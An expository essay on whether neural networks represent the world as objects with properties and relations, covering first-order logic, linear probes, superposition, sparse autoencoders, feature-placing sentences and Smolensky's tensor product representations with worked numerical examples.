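# Whether neural networks represent the world as objects with properties and relations

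## Objects, properties and relations, and what a network's activations are

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by putting long lists of numbers through many rounds of simple arithmetic. The numbers come from training instead of being chosen by hand, so people who want to know what they stand for have to work it out afterwards. This research is called interpretability. Neither interpretability researchers nor philosophers of mind have settled whether a network represents the world as formal logic does, as a collection of individual things that have properties and stand in relations to one another.

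There are at least four views of what a network's activations represent. Some researchers treat a network's internal state as a set of features, such as green and square, with nothing that represents the object itself. Others think that networks pair contents with roles, so that green goes with one item and blue with another. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the demand for such structure famous in 1988. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith held that ready-made objects and properties are the wrong units to start from. A fourth proposal is to interpret networks in terms of whole propositions, which can be true or false, such as that the square is green.

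### The logician's description

First-order logic, the standard textbook logic, uses constants, written a, b, c, to name single things and predicates to describe them. A one-place predicate such as Green stands for a property and takes one name, as in Green(a). A two-place predicate such as Chases stands for a relation and takes two names in order, as in Chases(a, b). The logic also has signs for identity (=), "not", "and", "if", "every" and "some".

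Formulas such as Green(a) and Chases(a, b) have no meaning until someone supplies an interpretation, which logicians also call a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines an interpretation as a domain, meaning a non-empty set of things to talk about, together with a function. The function assigns each constant a member of the domain, each one-place predicate a set of members (for Green, the green ones), and each two-place predicate a set of ordered pairs of members. Green(a) is true if the thing assigned to a is in the set for Green, and Chases(a, b) is true if the things assigned to a and b, in that order, form a pair in the set for Chases.

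Take a picture of a green square and a blue circle. Call one thing a and the other b, and the picture comes to four sentences:

Green(a), Square(a), Blue(b), Circle(b)

The letters a and b only show which properties belong to the same thing, and carry no information about colour or shape. The same letter in two sentences means that one thing has both properties. Most of what the notation can do depends on this.

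Suppose the two shapes exchange colours. The sentences become Blue(a), Square(a), Green(b), Circle(b). A bare list of the properties present (green, square, blue, circle) is the same for both pictures, but the sentences are different. Sentences can distinguish the pictures even without names. For example, "something is both green and square", or ∃x(Green(x) ∧ Square(x)), is true of the first picture and false of the second.

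If we add a green triangle, c, we can describe its colour as Green(c), using the predicate we already had for a, and any general rule about green things also covers c. Order matters in relations, since LeftOf(a, b) and LeftOf(b, a) contain the same symbols but cannot both be true.

Counting needs the identity sign, because a picture with two green squares has the same properties in it as a picture with one. To say that there are at least two, a logician writes that there is an x that is green and square, a y that is green and square, and that ¬(x = y). Without the last clause, x and y could be the same square. Identity also lets us say that two descriptions refer to the same thing. If one observer reports on "the green thing" and another on "the thing to the left of the circle", neither description settles whether they are talking about the same item. Let c be whatever the first observer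 means and d whatever the second means. If c = d, then whatever holds of c holds of d, and somebody who learns that the thing to the left of the circle is wooden has learned that the green thing is wooden.

Traditional logic looked for one subject and one predicate in every statement, so it took "Brutus killed Caesar" to be about Brutus and "Caesar was killed by Brutus" to be about Caesar. As The Philosophers' Magazine explains, the German logician Gottlob Frege read both as a relation, "x killed y", which is true of Brutus and Caesar in that order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* traces the main elements of his system to a book he published in 1879. In the system, "John is happy" becomes H(j), and "loves" takes two arguments. Strictly, Frege's predicates were functions that return a truth value, but later logicians took properties and relations as basic and kept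 the rest of the system. In 1884 Frege added an account of number, in which "there are eight planets" is a statement about the concept planet, namely that eight things fall under it.

Bertrand Russell (1918) argued in *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism* that a full account of the world must include facts about the properties and relations of things, as well as the things themselves. The simplest facts consist of one thing having a quality, or of two, three or more things standing in a relation. Russell's evidence that such facts have parts was that one part can change while the others stay the same. In "Socrates is mortal", for example, we can replace Socrates with Plato and keep the predicate, or replace "mortal" with "human" and keep Socrates. Russell also pointed out that anyone who knows the words and the grammar can understand a sentence they have never met before. A century later, both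 observations became the basis for experiments on neural networks.

Early AI researchers built descriptions of objects, properties and relations into their machines. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) proposed a program, the advice taker, that would plan a trip to the airport from premises such as at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home), plus the rule that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. Each object would have a "property list" of the specific things the program had recorded about it. McCarthy wanted people to be able to improve the machine's behaviour by telling it something, which required that interesting changes in behaviour could be expressed simply. He thought that nerve nets, the neural networks of the day, failed this requirement because small, interesting changes in behaviour did not correspond to simple changes in the net.

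Expert systems followed in the 1970s and 1980s, and then Cyc, a commercial store of common-sense knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* ranks Cyc as the largest effort so far to collect concepts and definitions in an expressive logic. Cyc's builders typed in its objects and predicates, so nobody had to investigate whether it contained them. Trained networks do need to be investigated, since they learn their representations from data. According to the same encyclopedia's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the products of machine learning typically have no visible relation to logic.

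### What a network holds

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many vision models cut an image into square patches. The model assigns each token or patch a list of numbers, often thousands long. Each layer of the network then computes new lists from the previous layer's lists. In today's language models, the new list for one token can draw on the lists for other tokens. The list for one token or patch at one layer is called an activation vector. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, describe each number in it as the output of one neuron, a small unit of computation.

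*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) prints two representations of the same sentence side by side: a syntax tree with the words at the tips of its branches, and a block of about fifty decimals starting 0.15164, 0.30177. Unlike in Green(a), nothing in the block of decimals shows where one word's contribution ends and the next one's begins.

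Such a block would be easiest to read if each concept had its own neuron, and sometimes one does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, report that researchers in the mid-2010s examined the neurons of small language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) explains that researchers looked for other units of explanation because concepts might not correspond to single neurons. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had already discussed an alternative, distributed encoding, in 1986. In this scheme, a concept is a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron is part of many such patterns.

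A "pattern over many neurons" is usually defined precisely as a direction. Suppose a network with two neurons encodes greenness along the direction (0.6, 0.8). We can calculate how green the input is by multiplying each activation by the matching number and adding the results. The activation vector (3, 1) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The vector (1, 2.5) also gives 2.6, although both neurons have different values. Greenness depends on both activations, so it can't be read from either neuron alone. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode features this way, each with its own direction, and an activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions. Superposition is the further idea that there can be more directions than neurons if the directions overlap slightly. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) interprets each weight as a measure of how strongly its feature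 is present in the input.

"Feature" has several meanings in this literature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things it can refer to, including single neurons, directions, and the entries in a dictionary of directions that a second network has learned. It is safest to use "feature" for the concept or regularity that a network encodes, such as green, and "direction" or "pattern of activity" for what represents it in the network.

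Researchers can find the direction for green by training a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a given piece of information from activations. They run many pictures through the network, label each activation vector "green present" or "green absent", and train the probe on these examples, fitting one weight for each neuron. They then test it on pictures it wasn't trained on. A linear probe is a direction with a threshold. If it does well on the new pictures, researchers often conclude that the network represents green.

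That inference is too hasty. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) takes four published results of this type, in which a probe recovered some property of the world from a language model, and reruns the analyses on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. This comparison is sensible because a probe can succeed using only associations between words. A probe may also find information in an activation vector that the rest of the network doesn't use.

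To close the second gap, researchers use interventions. They edit the activations while the network is running and check whether its behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. In the two-neuron example, adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the vector (3, 1) gives (4.2, 2.6), and the greenness reading rises from 2.6 to 4.6. If the network then starts labelling things green, the direction affects its behaviour. The best-known real case, cited by McCoy and colleagues, involved a component of a language model's activations that encoded the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified this component, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

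### Three questions that people run together

Asking whether the two descriptions match mixes three separate questions: what the world is like, what a network's representations are about, and how the network encodes that content.

Whether the world consists of objects with properties is a question for metaphysics. Russell thought it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Logical Atomism* summarises his view as the claim that there are many independently existing things with qualities and relations. But he did not think that everyday nouns name those things. He said that nothing in a fact about Piccadilly corresponds to the word "Piccadilly", and he thought much the same of "Socrates". So one can fully accept the logician's form of description and still be unsure what the objects are. People who build knowledge bases mostly don't address the question. In computing, an ontology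 lists what a program has to assume exists for some purpose, and it may include things that metaphysicians would reject.

Whether a network represents such objects is a question about the content of its representations, whatever metaphysicians conclude about the objects themselves. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a useful distinction from the philosophy of mind between content and vehicle. The content of a representation is what it is about, and the vehicle is the internal item that carries the content, such as a neuron's activity or a direction in activation space. A language model trained on text about Paris might represent facts about the city, or it might represent only how the word "Paris" behaves among other words, and the city exists either way. The content could be an object, a property, a relation, or an entire fact,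 such as that Paris is the capital of France.

The remaining question about encoding is whether the vehicles have parts that correspond to objects and to predicates. An answer about contents does not settle this. At sea, the white-and-blue flag for the letter A means that a diver is down and that other vessels should keep clear. The message is about a diver, some vessels and the distance between them, yet no part of the flag stands for the diver. Conversely, a knowledge base with the entries Detective(holmes) and LivesWith(holmes, watson) has separate parts for objects and predicates, even though Sherlock Holmes is fictional.

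Much of the imprecision in claims about what networks represent comes from conflating these. Suppose a probe finds green in an activation vector. This could mean that the vector represents that a is green, that there is something green about, or that the word "green" came up earlier. The result also doesn't show whether anything in the vector stands for a. When Keser and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, researchers could already match activations to one-place predicates, such as whether a region of an image is striped, but the relations they could extract were mostly limited to how similar two concepts are. A good deal of the evidence was therefore about properties, and it came from methods that had no way to represent the objects that have them.

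### What would count as success

Experiments can address the question about encoding most directly, so the requirements for answering yes should be definite.

First, the encoding needs separable parts. Something in the activations should represent green, something else should represent square, and something should mark that both belong to the object a. The parts need not be individual neurons or sit in different places, as long as a fixed calculation can recover each one. A network that learned a separate pattern for every combination would not meet this requirement. With ten colours and ten shapes, it could store a hundred unrelated patterns, one for each coloured shape, and answer every question about a single shape correctly, but nothing in it would correspond to Green. A network with separable parts would need only twenty patterns, plus a way of combining them.

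An analyst can always arrange a hundred patterns in a ten-by-ten grid, so the grid alone doesn't show that the patterns are built from parts. A second requirement is therefore that the parts be reused in new combinations. If green is a real part, what one learns about it from green squares and green circles should predict how the network encodes a green triangle. McCoy and colleagues ran a test of this kind on language. They built a formula that produces a vector for a sentence from one vector for each word and one for each grammatical position, and they fitted it to a network's own vectors. The sentences used for fitting included the word "scientist", but never as the subject. The formula still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. The combination was new only to the formula, since a language model has read many sentences about what scientists do. The test is still informative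 about how the network encodes sentences, because the formula would have failed if the network used a special pattern for "scientist" as the subject, unrelated to its other patterns.

Passing this test would not mean that a network contains anything like sentences. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) argues that even representing roles independently of what fills them does not require a language-like format, since some perceptual representations probably do this too. So someone can find objects and predicates in a network's activations and remain neutral on whether it thinks in a language.

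The third requirement is that editing one part of the representation changes behaviour accordingly. A formula may fit the vectors well and still describe structure that the network does not use. In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues gave a network the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and edited its representation so that "clever" moved from the subject's adjective to the object's. The network then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is a much more demanding test than the bridge experiment. Amplifying the bridge feature shows that a feature affects behaviour, whereas moving "clever" keeps the same words and changes only whom "clever" describes.

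For the green square and the blue circle, the equivalent would be to edit the activations so that a is represented as red, and then ask the network about the picture. Its output should now describe a as red, but still describe a as a square and the circle as blue. The unchanged answers matter as much as the changed one, because an edit that only increases red across the whole state could easily produce the right answer about the square while also changing the circle to red.

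## The view that activations hold a set of features and no objects

The simplest way to read an activation vector is as a list of features with a strength for each. For a picture of a green square, the list might have green at 0.9 and square at 0.7, but it would have no entry for the thing that is both. This reading takes the linear representation hypothesis at face value. In symbols:

x = Σ aᵢvᵢ

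Here x is the activation vector, each vᵢ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of one feature, and aᵢ is that feature's strength. Most strengths are zero because any one sentence or picture involves few of the things a network can represent. The calculation that read off greenness in the two-neuron example is written ⟨x, vᵢ⟩. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) point out in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that the result is roughly aᵢ if few features are active and their directions are nearly at right angles.

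### The case for sums

The design of today's language models suits representations that are sums. Most of these models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, instead of replacing it. Barez and colleagues write this out layer by layer to show that a token's vector at any depth is its starting vector plus everything the layers have added since. Sums are also easy for the network to use, because a neuron in the next layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, which is the same calculation that measures a feature's strength. If green is a direction, one neuron can detect it in a single step.

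There is plenty of evidence for particular directions. In 2013, researchers found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", which suggested that the vectors contain a direction for gender. The evidence from such analogies was weaker on a larger test, where one well-known set of word vectors solved under 30% of them, compared with 75% on an early test. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many later findings from language models, including directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and liberal or conservative perspective.

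Researchers sometimes find a direction only when they look for the right feature. In a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello, linear probes could tell black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead had to tell the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's. The network had a simple code for the board, but it marked stones as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white, as a human would.

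Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version is false because some models, for example, represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak version is so loose that it is hard to say what would refute it. A defender of the view in this section needs an intermediate claim, that most of what an activation vector represents is a sum of feature directions and none of it stands for objects.

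### Room for more features than neurons

A network with d neurons has room for only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but for many more if the directions can overlap slightly. For example, if coin flips set each entry of two 10,000-entry vectors to +0.01 or −0.01, both vectors have length 1. Their overlap ⟨v₁, v₂⟩ is a sum of 10,000 terms, each +0.0001 or −0.0001, which mostly cancel, typically leaving about 0.01. The chance of an overlap above 0.1 is less than one in 10²¹.

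*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses this kind of calculation to show that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, which is the mathematical basis for superposition. For example, 10,000 neurons have room for at least about 70 billion directions with overlaps below 0.1.

Because the directions overlap, every active feature slightly disturbs the readings of the others. Suppose ten active features each overlap with the direction for green by 0.1. The reading for green is then 1, although nothing in the picture is green. The number of features active at once, which Garg and colleagues call k, is therefore more tightly limited than the total number of features, m. They prove that a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features and read each one with a weighted sum,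 and that no arrangement can do much better. The number of neurons needed quadruples when k doubles, but only doubles when m is squared.

A more complex decoder could recover the features from far fewer neurons, roughly k log(m/k). But a network's next layer is not such a decoder, and adding a threshold to its weighted sum hardly reduces the number of neurons needed. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish the claim that features are stored as a sum from the claim that they can be read from that sum in one linear step. Researchers often treat the two claims as one.

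None of this shows that trained networks use superposition. Superposition would explain why single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but neurons can also respond this way in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Barez and colleagues therefore still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

A probe finds the direction for a concept that a researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a small network with one wide middle layer, which often has several times as many units as the activation vector has entries. Given an activation vector h, it first computes a strength for every unit:

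z = σ(W_in h + b_in)

W_in and b_in are numbers that training adjusts, and σ, in the basic design, sets negative results to zero. Each unit also has a direction of its own. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its unit's strength and adds up the results to get ĥ, its reconstruction of h. Training adjusts the weights and directions to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large body of text:

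‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ, which sets the penalty's weight. Because every active unit adds to the penalty, training favours reconstructions from a few directions. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, since the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. One popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the largest strengths, commonly between 32 and 150.

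The result is a dictionary of unnamed directions. To label a direction, researchers usually show a language model the passages that activate that direction and ask for a description. They then test how well the model can use the description to predict the direction's activity on other passages.

In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. Its largest autoencoder had about 34 million units and read the residual stream in the middle of the model. One unit was the Golden Gate Bridge component from the earlier example, and many units responded to the same concept in several languages, or in both text and images. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) describe another experiment from the same work. When asked for the best way to get to a shop down the street, Claude answered "Walk". After Anthropic's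 researchers set a unit for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum activation, Claude answered "Walk across the bridge". The work strongly supported the idea that large models contain usable directions for abstract concepts, though Anthropic thought its list was still orders of magnitude short of complete.

### How reliable the features are

Ronge and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 units for each of the model's 32 layers. They got the same basic results. A coffee unit in layer 18 responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and it responded more strongly when a sentence was more closely related to coffee. When the researchers amplified the unit, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

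Other units did not match their labels. A unit in layer 29 with the label "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The unit apparently responds to the letters "coff". Another unit, supposedly for climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

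Layer 18 alone had five units with coffee in their labels. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each of these labels, such as "WiFi" for café culture, and found that the units' responses did not match their own terms. Across all the layers, more than 150 units had coffee in their labels. Three had identical labels but differed in what activated them and how they affected the output. These are selected examples from one model, so we can't infer from them how common the failures are, but they show that an automatic label is weak evidence of what a unit represents.

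Some of the trouble comes from the training objective, which favors using one unit over two, so a specific unit can replace a general one on some inputs. Barez and colleagues give the example of a unit for words that start with S, which is inactive on "short" because a unit for that particular word is active instead. The number of units for a concept also depends on the size of the dictionary. Anthropic's autoencoder with a million units had one for San Francisco, the version with four million had two, and the version with 34 million had eleven. We have no obvious reason to prefer any of these counts as the number of San Francisco features in Claude.

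Even with the dictionary size fixed, retraining the same autoencoder on the same data from a different random start often recovers fewer than half of the original features, although the frequent and clear ones tend to be stable. Barez and colleagues recommend treating a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition among several. One proposed remedy makes the decomposition unique by fine-tuning the language model together with its autoencoder while forcing the directions to be at right angles, but the dictionary then describes a modified network.

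Such a dictionary also leaves some things out. In an 18-layer language model, researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to replace part of each layer's computation with a reconstruction from learned features. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's for only about half of the prompts.

A defender of the view can accept most of this, because the directions could exist even if the method for finding them is poor. The instability is harder to dismiss, because if two different dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, good reconstruction alone doesn't show that either is the set of features the network holds.

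### Describing the world without subjects

The idea that one can describe the world without mentioning objects is older than interpretability research. In *Individuals* (1959), the philosopher P. F. Strawson called sentences such as "it is raining here" and "there is snow there" feature-placing sentences. Han (2009), in *Feature-Placing Sentences and the Canonical Scheme*, explains that such a sentence combines an expression for a feature with an expression for a place. The feature is a general kind of stuff, like snow or water, rather than a particular thing or a property of one.

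The "it" in "it is raining" refers to nothing. Han illustrates this with two uses of "it is cold". If somebody says it about a poker, we can ask what is cold and be told "the poker", but the question makes no sense if they are talking about the weather.

The philosopher Ian Hacking imagined a whole language that works like this, where "whale spouting" conveys that the features of whale and spouting occur together at a place the context indicates. W. V. Quine thought that infants start out in a similar position. For an adult, a mother is a single body that comes and goes, red is scattered over many things, and water is a stuff. Quine suggested that for the infant all three are alike, each a recurring part of what goes on, so that the child's attitude is "more mama, more red, more water".

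Activation vectors fit this pattern well. Each image patch or token is a place, and its activation vector is a sum of the features found there. If the green square fills one patch and the blue circle fills another, a vision model can keep the colours apart without representing either shape as an object. This is the best version of the view because it explains how a network could handle many ordinary cases with features alone.

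When one vector has to cover two things, location no longer reliably shows which features belong together. If a blue circle is painted on a green square, for example, all four features are in the same place. Networks also move information around as they run, so the vector for one token may come to describe several things from earlier in the text.

Quine showed that logic can do without names, but this does not support the view, because logic without names still involves objects. He replaced "Socrates is wise" with a sentence to the effect that exactly one thing "socratizes" and that it is wise. The new sentence has no name, but it still has a variable whose possible values are objects. Han therefore objects to Hacking's suggestion that a feature-placing language has much the same force as logic without names. The formula ∃x(Whale(x) ∧ Spouting(x)) is about a thing that is a whale and is spouting,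 while "Whale spouting" need not be about a thing.

Quine also eliminated the variables. This is harder, because a variable can link a place in one predicate to a different place in another, and these links can cross. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Combinatory Logic* (2008) describes how the logician Moses Schönfinkel published a solution in 1924 and Quine worked on an alternative from the late 1930s. Quine's version adds operators that turn predicates into other predicates. One swaps places, so that "chases" becomes "is chased by". Another merges two places into one, so that "chases" becomes "chases itself". With a few more operators, every sentence of first-order logic has an equivalent without variables.

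We can see what the merging operator contributes by describing the green square with three operators, here given plain names. Join(Green, Square) is a two-place predicate, true of x and y if x is green and y is square. Some fills one place with "something", and Merge makes two places one. Compare:

Some(Some(Join(Green, Square))): something is green and something is square.

Some(Merge(Join(Green, Square))): something is both green and square.

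Both sentences are true of the picture with the green square and the blue circle, but only the first stays true if the two shapes exchange colours. Quine's proof is therefore not enough to support the view. It shows that a description can do without names and variables if it has an operator like Merge to replace them, and a plain sum of feature directions has no such operator.

### Swapping the colours

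We can run the same test on vectors. Give each feature three numbers, and for simplicity ignore the rule that directions have length 1:

green = (2, 0, 1), blue = (0, 1, 2), square = (1, 1, 0), circle = (1, 0, 0)

The green square is then (3, 1, 1) and the blue circle is (1, 1, 2), which add up to (4, 2, 3). After the swap, the blue square is (1, 2, 2) and the green circle is (3, 0, 1), which also add up to (4, 2, 3). The sums match whatever numbers are chosen, because the order of addition doesn't matter. A better probe can't tell the two pictures apart, because any calculation on (4, 2, 3) gives the same answer for both. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck, which have the same sum.

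Adding features together also doesn't show how many things there are. Two green squares add up to (6, 2, 2), which could equally be one thing with both features at double strength. The strengths could record which features belong together if everything about the square had strength 1 and everything about the circle had strength 2. They would then in effect be labels for a and b, and would no longer measure how strongly each feature is present.

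A defender could reply that the network has a single feature for green squares, rather than separate features for green and square. This distinguishes the pictures, but it requires a feature for every combination of colour and shape. Fifty colours and fifty shapes would need 2,500 features instead of 100, and adding twenty sizes would raise that to 50,000 instead of 120. If the network also needs a feature for each case of one coloured shape being to the left of another, that adds about 6.25 million features, even without sizes.

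Storing them is less of a problem than it looks, because the number of neurons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features. Going from 100 features to 2,500 raises the logarithmic term in Garg and colleagues' formula by only 70%. Our picture would also have two active features instead of four, which reduces the number of neurons needed by more than the longer list increases it.

The main difficulty is learning, because the network would have to attach anything it learned about green things in general to fifty features, one for each shape, including shapes it had never seen in green.

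Combination features occur in practice. Wattenberg and Viégas mention a language model from a 2023 study by Anthropic in which an autoencoder found one feature for prepositions in scientific and statistical writing and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general feature for English prepositions. Networks may therefore use some combination features, but it would be surprising if they used one for every pairing of a property with a thing.

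### Keeping the sum and marking the position

Wattenberg and Viégas discuss a cheaper repair, which researchers have proposed several times under different names. Let x be the sum of features for one item and y the sum for another. Instead of adding x and y directly, the network first transforms each with its own fixed matrix:

r = Ax + By

In the example, suppose A leaves a vector unchanged and B moves each number one place to the right and the last number to the front. B turns the blue circle, (1, 1, 2), into (2, 1, 1), and adding the green square, (3, 1, 1), gives (5, 2, 2). If we swap the colours, B turns the green circle, (3, 0, 1), into (1, 3, 0), and adding the blue square, (1, 2, 2), gives (2, 5, 2). The two pictures now have different vectors.

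With thousands of neurons and random matrices of a suitable kind, the transformed directions are nearly at right angles to the originals. We read r along A·green to find out whether the first item is green, and along B·green for the second item. In effect, the matrices create two slots in the same set of neurons. Two slots for 50 colours and 50 shapes take 200 directions, and three take 300, still far below 2,500. These directions interfere with each other more than 100 would, so the scheme gets worse as the list of items grows.

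Transformers already do something similar. When they move information from one token's vector to another's, they multiply it by a matrix and then add the result to the second vector. Wattenberg and Viégas say the match is imperfect, since real transformers have other steps in between and their matrices aren't guaranteed to keep the slots well apart.

With this repair, r is still a weighted sum of directions, so the linear representation hypothesis could be true of a network that keeps its objects apart. The directions now have different meanings. A·green means that the first item is green, so the slot plays the same role as the letter a in Green(a). Evidence that activations are sums of directions is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a network doesn't represent objects. Other schemes include tensor products, which multiply vectors together before adding them.

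If networks do use slots, Wattenberg and Viégas expect methods that search for a plain list of features to find duplicates, which they call echo features. Suppose a network has m features and its activation vectors have the form x + Ay. A sparse autoencoder will then tend to find 2m directions, v and Av for each feature, without showing that the two are related.

Echoes could also mislead anyone who wants to control a model. In one hypothetical case, a layer takes the previous token's vector, transforms it by a matrix A, and adds the result to the current token's vector. A researcher trains a probe for toxic content on the last token of many prompts, which is a harmless function word, and the probe learns the direction A·toxic. This direction predicts toxicity well, but subtracting it leaves the original toxic direction in place, and the original may have more influence on the next word.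 Several groups have found that the best direction for predicting a behaviour differs from the best one for changing it, and echoes are one possible explanation.

The coffee units in Llama may include some echoes, though an autoencoder that splits one concept into several would also produce near-duplicates. Ronge and colleagues found that a unit labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not respond to "coffee" alone, but did respond to words that followed "cup of" or "drank", including "poison". This behavior especially suggests an echo, because we would expect it if each token's vector carries a transformed copy of the words just before it. Wattenberg and Viégas propose a better test, which is to look for a single matrix that maps many features onto their apparent duplicates.

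They also expect the methods to miss some information, which they call dark matter. If a network combines features by multiplying them, a thousand features yield a million possible pairs, and most pairs are rare. An autoencoder might be trained on enough text to learn features for "inspiring" and "architecture" but not enough to learn one for "inspiring architecture". The methods may also miss information that isn't in any single vector, since the relation between two words can lie in the difference between their vectors.

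The hardest network to describe as a list of features is one that ties words together with arbitrary markers, as some language models seem to do. Two tokens belong together if their markers are similar, and the markers can differ from one text to the next, just as a logician can call the green square *a* on one page and *b* on another. No marker has a fixed meaning, so there may be no recurring direction for an autoencoder to find, even if the network depends on the markers to track which thing is green.

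## The view that networks pair contents with roles

A plain sum of features can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". A network could distinguish them by storing each word with its position, so that cats are the subject in the first sentence and the object in the second. Researchers call the position a role and the content that fills it a filler. If networks work this way, an activation vector is still a sum, but each term represents a filler paired with its role.

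### The argument over recombinable parts

The idea developed in a dispute about connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks, which became popular in the 1980s. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed with connectionists that the mind contains representations, but objected that connectionist representations lacked combinatorial structure. A representation with such structure has parts that can occur in other representations, and its meaning depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* gives the example of "Mary loves John", whose content depends on the content of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor".

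The best-known evidence for such structure is that thought is systematic. Someone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. We would expect this if both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. If each thought were a separate pattern, a mind could easily have one without the other.

*Systematicity redux* describes the resulting challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. If neural networks can't explain why thought is systematic, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by building the structured symbols that Fodor and Pylyshyn already believed in, they only implement the old theory in a new way.

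In 1987 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky presented a proposal for how vectors could have recombinable parts, and he published it at length in 1990. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists it among several models offered as answers to the challenge, and objects that it was generally unclear whether they succeeded. Smolensky thought the learning methods of the time were too weak for a network to learn such representations of language by itself. But he expected that if networks ever did learn them, explaining the result would require the same kind of mathematics.

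### The tensor product, step by step

Smolensky's scheme is the tensor product representation. In the version that McCoy and colleagues use, the vector for a structure is:

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Each fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ is the vector for its role. The tensor product, ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector, which gives a grid of numbers. We add up the grids for all the pairs. The matrix W then turns the total into a vector of the length the network uses, and b is a vector that is the same for every input.

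We can try this on the green square and the blue circle, with one role for each object and leaving out W and b for now. With the same feature vectors as before, the green square is (3, 1, 1) and the blue circle is (1, 1, 2). Let the role vectors be r_a = (1, 0) and r_b = (0, 1). The grid for the green square in role a has the rows (3, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0), and the grid for the blue circle in role b has the rows (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, 2). The scene is their sum:

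(3, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2)

If the shapes exchange colours, the blue square is (1, 2, 2), the green circle is (3, 0, 1), and the rows become (1, 3), (2, 0), (2, 1). The plain sum was (4, 2, 3) for both pictures, but the grids differ.

To find out what fills role a, we multiply each row by r_a, number by number, and add the results. The first row gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, and all three together give (3, 1, 1), which is exactly the green square. This step is called unbinding. We can also split the grid further, because the green square's vector is itself the sum of green and square. The whole scene is then:

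green ⊗ r_a + square ⊗ r_a + blue ⊗ r_b + circle ⊗ r_b

These four terms correspond one-to-one with the logician's four sentences, Green(a), Square(a), Blue(b) and Circle(b). The vector r_a has the same function as the letter a.

Recovery was exact because the role vectors were at right angles. If instead r_a = (1, 0) and r_b = (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 0.6, and the rows of the grid become (3.6, 0.8), (1.6, 0.8), (2.2, 1.6). Unbinding with r_a then gives (3.6, 1.6, 2.2), which is the vector for the green square plus 0.6 times the vector for the blue circle.

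We can remove the leak by unbinding with a different vector, u_a = (1, −0.75), whose overlap is 1 with r_a and 0 with r_b. The first row gives 3.6 − 0.6 = 3, the second 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, and the third 2.2 − 1.2 = 1, which recovers the green square. The vector (0, 1.25) recovers the blue circle in the same way. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, explain that such unbinding vectors exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors with two numbers therefore allow exact recovery of only two objects, and a third object requires longer role vectors.

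The correction also magnifies random errors in the grid, by about a quarter in this case because u_a has length 1.25. If r_b were (0.96, 0.28), much closer to r_a, the unbinding vector would have length 3.6, and errors would more than triple. A network with many similar roles could therefore mix up its objects in practice, even if it could separate them without noise.

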